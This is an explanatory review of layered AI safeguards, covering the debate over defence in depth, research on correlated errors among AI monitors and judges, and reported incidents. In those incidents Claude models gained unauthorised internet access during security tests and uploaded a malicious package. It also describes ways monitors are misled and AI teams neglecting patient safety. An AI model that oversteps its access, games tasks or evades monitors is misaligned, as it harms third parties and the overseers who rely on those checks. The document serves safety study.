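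The Arbital commenter who thought it speculative that training might produce a malicious superintelligence also objected to the comparison with security. The commenter distinguished two problems and accepted that both were real. Developers might train an AI to pursue X, succeed, and discover that they did not want X, or they might train it to pursue X and get an AI that pursues Y. But the commenter thought Yudkowsky had merely asserted that avoiding creating an adversary was like defending against one.

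The reply was that both problems involve anticipating what a powerful search might find. Developers who choose X have to foresee all the strange ways of achieving it, and may be worse at this than the AI. An AI that pursues Y might also pretend to pursue X, so developers could fix every difference they noticed and still miss others. This makes security thinking useful earlier than Pope suggests, though it does not show that training usually produces such an AI.

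The commenter also opposed putting security first on practical grounds, because many approaches to controlling AI had more basic faults, such as making an AI a hundred times as expensive to run. Researchers had limited time, and could fail by ignoring those faults just as surely as by overlooking an adversary. The commenter proposed finding workable methods first and then scrutinising them more harshly, which was probably also the right order in the early days of cryptography.

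### When no single method is dependable

Many defenders of layering would use a single reliable method if they had one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that no single brilliant insight will make AI safe, and that developers need to build layers of protection now because adopting them takes years. Replacing MD5, a widely used hash function, was similarly slow. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

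Barak considers detection even more important than prevention in the most dangerous cases. A model that refuses a harmful request leaves the person free to try again, and one success may be enough. If the developer monitors for suspicious requests, the person has to avoid detection every time. With a 5% chance of detection at each request, someone who makes 100 requests has a 0.6% chance of going undetected. Developers can also flag a request on weaker evidence than they would need to refuse it, because flagging does not inconvenience honest users.

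This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent across requests, which is as questionable as assuming that layers fail independently. Someone who finds a kind of request that the monitor never flags can repeat it a hundred times undetected. Detection also comes too late if the first successful attempt does irreversible harm.

Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge answers they could not judge alone. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Shah and colleagues expect that "there will remain some holes", so they add a second line meant to prevent severe harm even if the model is misaligned. Developers treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. A monitor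 that is cheap to run checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one that costs more to run.

This resembles Yudkowsky's arrangement of a primary line with fallbacks, but he wants a first line that developers can expect to hold by itself. Shah and colleagues call their plan a research agenda and do not claim to have such a line yet. To reduce correlated failure, they want separate teams to build and attack the protections, so that builders and attackers are less likely to share blind spots. They also warn that AI monitors might be misaligned and withhold reports of another AI's misconduct. Training a model to satisfy its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, which would damage both lines of defence at once.

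Nanda, who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, reached a similar position after giving up a more hopeful one. He used to think interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because an AI can easily say what people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He now thinks neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour will be highly reliable against superintelligence without a breakthrough. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He recommends treating interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", which might catch deception that other methods miss.

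How much interpretability adds depends on whether it fails in different cases from other safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this question for current alignment methods. It also depends on how much of a model researchers can understand. One commenter on Nanda's post estimated that the best explanations so far accounted for only 20% to 50% of the small parts of a model they covered, which means a lot could go undetected. Later in 2025, Nanda reported in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had stopped aiming for complete understanding and was concentrating on methods it could test on existing models.

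Nanda expects early transformative systems to be much easier to control than superintelligence, and a method that makes them safer is worth having even if it stops working later. He does not present layers as a solution for superintelligence. He thinks people must either not build it, get less powerful AI to find better methods first, or ["roll the dice"].

### Many layers or one strong one

Since money and researchers are limited, building more layers can mean building weaker ones. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that spreading effort makes sense when further work on one layer brings diminishing returns, when different layers stop different threats, or when even a carefully checked layer may have an unnoticed flaw. A layer that eventually fails can also delay a threat and alert the defenders.

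One strong layer may be better than many weak ones against a capable adversary, who can get through any number of layers if they are all below a certain standard. Delaney's example is a government's hackers, who would get past any number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs. Chris Leong, commenting on the post, compared such a defence to lining up six children in front of a tank.

A simple formula shows where the balance lies. Suppose that in a fraction c of cases one trick defeats every layer, and that in the remaining cases k layers fail independently, each with probability p. Then

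P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)pᵏ

Suppose the choice is between ten weak layers that each fail half the time and one strong layer that fails 1% of the time. The weak layers are better if no single trick defeats them all, because they then fail together only about 0.1% of the time. If such a trick exists in 5% of cases, they fail together about 5.1% of the time, and the strong layer is better. Adding more weak layers would never bring that rate below 5%.

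Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent one may fail, and do not treat layering as a reason to accept weaker barriers. Delaney agreed that several strong layers would be ideal but said they might cost too much.

Some of Delaney's reasons support a portfolio of research more than a stack. People with different skills can contribute to different methods, so abandoning everything except, for example, theoretical computer science would waste a great deal of talent. This holds even if developers end up using only one of the methods. A single researcher, though, may achieve more by concentrating on one problem than by working on several.

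For superintelligence, Delaney would much prefer one strong argument for safety, with steps that people can easily check, to many vaguer ones. He admits that such arguments are hard to find, and that even a convincing one might contain an unforeseen mistake. He also worries that researchers may find the central problem so difficult that they build many smaller defences instead of trying to solve it. He thinks somebody will eventually have to solve it unless weaker AIs can do the work, and that having them do it is probably the main reasonable plan.

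## Where the two sides part, and the evidence

Defenders and critics of layering mostly accept the same arithmetic. They disagree about whether AI safeguards fail together, whether adding one makes the others less effective, and whether AI systems look for ways past them. By late 2026 researchers had some evidence on each point, though much of it came from exam questions or from one company's models.

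### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn compared seven alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which they posted in October 2025 and published in July 2026. They listed seven conditions that might make a technique fail and reasoned, without running experiments, about which techniques each condition threatens. They call the analysis exploratory.

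Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train language models. Learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Learning from AI feedback uses ratings from another AI, which follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the imperfect answers of a weaker supervisor.

The other four approaches would change more. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can manage, then trains a stronger AI on the result.

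| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | safe | safe | safe | unclear | safe | at risk | at risk |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in jumps | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | unclear | safe |
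| AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | at risk | safe | safe |
| AIs collude with each other | safe | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | unclear | safe |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | safe | safe |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | safe | safe |
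| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | at risk |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback is vulnerable to five of them. A developer who combined all three would gain little protection against the conditions they share. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both, and it also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate, and the mathematical results supporting debate rely on idealised assumptions.

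Some of the table's entries are doubtful. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. This inconsistency appears in both the preprint and the published version. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two. Extreme capability is also marked as unclear for Scientist AI in the table but described as a failure mode in the text. Neither discrepancy affects the overlap among the three techniques closest to current practice.

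However, two techniques that share a weakness might still fail on different cases, because Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which developers hope will catch what training misses.

A reader of a news article about the preprint raised the more basic objection that an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The reader concluded that studying their correlation doesn't matter, except perhaps for current systems. This is a good reason not to trust a correlation measured on ordinary cases. But an adversary can only cause joint failures that are possible, and a list of shared weaknesses is a rough guide to which ones are. Some of the conditions, such as whether developers will pay for safety, are also outside an AI's control.

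Researchers could settle more of this by running real safeguards on the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study that did so with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Failures were correlated in all fifteen pairs of safeguards that could be compared, with coefficients between 0.30 and 0.75, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is perfect correlation. Almost all the correlation between different kinds of safeguard disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty. Differences in difficulty are still enough to make layers fail together, as the θ formula showed. The study covered only attacks made in a single message, and its researchers concluded that their data could not show whether the safeguards shared a deeper flaw.

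### When one model checks another

Many proposed layers are themselves language models that check the work of other language models. They add little if they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

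similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

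The researchers also had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

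Goel and colleagues mention a case that directly involves safeguards. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, to complement training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two have similar effects on a model, so a developer who counted them as separate layers would overestimate the protection.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different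 designs.

This matters when a checker works out its own answer and compares it with the model's. If both make the same mistake, the checker will approve it. At the 60% rate, it would approve most of the errors on questions that both get wrong.

Larger groups of models also provide less protection than their numbers suggest. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

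n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of those 51 items may have had the wrong official answer, which would make every judge look mistaken.

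Testing safeguards in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading language models were all wrong on 3.3% of 480 questions. A standard statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%, a thirtieth of that rate. The gap remained when the analysis included only one model from each company. A developer who measured every pair of layers and extrapolated to the whole stack could underestimate joint failure in the same way.

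Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between general language models and a different kind of AI judge, though disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the correlation.

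There is some evidence that using different models helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that AI reviewers found. The overlap was 52.2% when the same model reviewed the work twice, and between 37% and 46% when two different models reviewed it. A different model therefore seems to add more than a second review by the same one, although the study compared the problems the reviewers found, not the ones they both missed.

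Together, these studies make it a poor default to assume that layers built from language models fail independently. They are weaker evidence of how often a monitor would miss an AI's dangerous action, because most of them used exam questions or marking tasks. A better test would run a complete set of safeguards on realistic dangerous actions and count how often all of them failed on the same action.

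### Whether layers weaken each other

A new layer can also change how the existing ones behave. Someone who knows a colleague will check their work may check it less carefully themselves. Suppose one checker misses 10% of problems, and adding a second makes both careless. If each now misses more than about 32%, together they miss more than the first did alone, even if their misses are independent, because 0.32 × 0.32 is more than 0.10.

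*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can neglect safety in a similar way when they share a task. In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% brought the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

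The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model from Anthropic's Claude family. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two.

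A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave a different ranking. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from a team's results on another task.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4. The model had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap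 less well.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. In some teams, each programmer needed a reviewer's approval before finishing, which is close to adding a safety layer. This did not consistently bring teams up to the level of a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety was also unreliable.

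The best results came when one agent was responsible for safety and could change any part of the program, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. This combination closed most of the gap on both tasks, except for one model on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues think the written requirements mainly made agents more cautious, since they did little to increase testing.

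These experiments show that a team can be less safe than one of its members working alone, and that a reviewer may add little. They do not show that adding a reviewer made anyone careless, because teams without reviewers already had the problem. To test whether it does, researchers would have to compare how carefully the same agents check their work with and without a reviewer they know about. A filter that applies a fixed rule works the same way whether or not another filter comes after it, but the people who maintain it might become less careful.

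### Whether AI systems look for holes

The case against layers is strongest if an AI searches for ways past them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left them connected.

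In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, because it expected its fictional target to install it. To open an account, it tried many email providers and looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found an email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

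Mythos 5 searched for a way past obstacles for more than a thousand actions, but it was trying to finish the task it had been given. Anthropic found no attempt in any of the four incidents to hide evidence, evade oversight or pursue a separate goal. That finding does not cover another incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

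Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1% of its actions. Extra hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so, but did not significantly change what it did. It gave up its original upload plan only when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the target was live.

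This bias also weakened another layer. Anthropic tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its cyber classifiers look for hacking, its auto mode checks an agent's actions before they happen, and its offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Cyber classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | would have blocked it | would have denied 66% of actions | flagged about 1% of actions |
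| Claude Opus 4.7 | would have blocked it | would have denied 55% of actions | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | would have blocked it | would have denied 7% of actions | would have flagged the incident |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The same faulty argument therefore misled both the model and the monitor meant to catch its mistakes, with no sign that the model was trying to fool the monitor. But removing the reasoning would not work in every case, because the monitor caught the internal research model only when that model wrote about the harm it had caused.

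The table also contains some of the best evidence for layering. Auto mode and the offline monitor each largely failed on one incident, but on different ones, so together they would have caught all three. Littlewood and Strigini recommended looking for this kind of complementary weakness. However, three incidents is a small sample, and Anthropic had not been using these safeguards in the tests. Anthropic leaves the cyber classifiers and auto mode out of ordinary security testing because both flag so much of it, so a single problem removed two layers at once.

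Layered safeguards can handle an AI that searches clumsily for ways around them. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with auto mode on, the model often tried to get around a block, but it made only simple changes and auto mode usually blocked it again. Anthropic therefore expects that auto mode would have broadly stopped the model, although it ran few such tests.

In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, so greater capability has not simply made Claude models more reckless. How developers train a model seems to matter a great deal, as Pope's critic thought. Anthropic deliberately trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged it to exploit flaws in its tasks. That version carried out a simulated attack on another company in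 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did so.

The newer models' lower rates are hard to interpret. These models did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests. Anthropic's pre-release checks had also failed to reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and the company warns that more capable models may subvert its monitoring or behave better when they recognise a test. A lack of visible concealment is much weaker evidence about models that might be good at concealing things than about models that are bad at it.

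Developers can measure part of what remains unknown by giving each new model full details of a complete set of safeguards, instructing it to get past them, and counting how often it succeeds. This would show whether the model can find a way through every layer, but not whether it would try without being asked.
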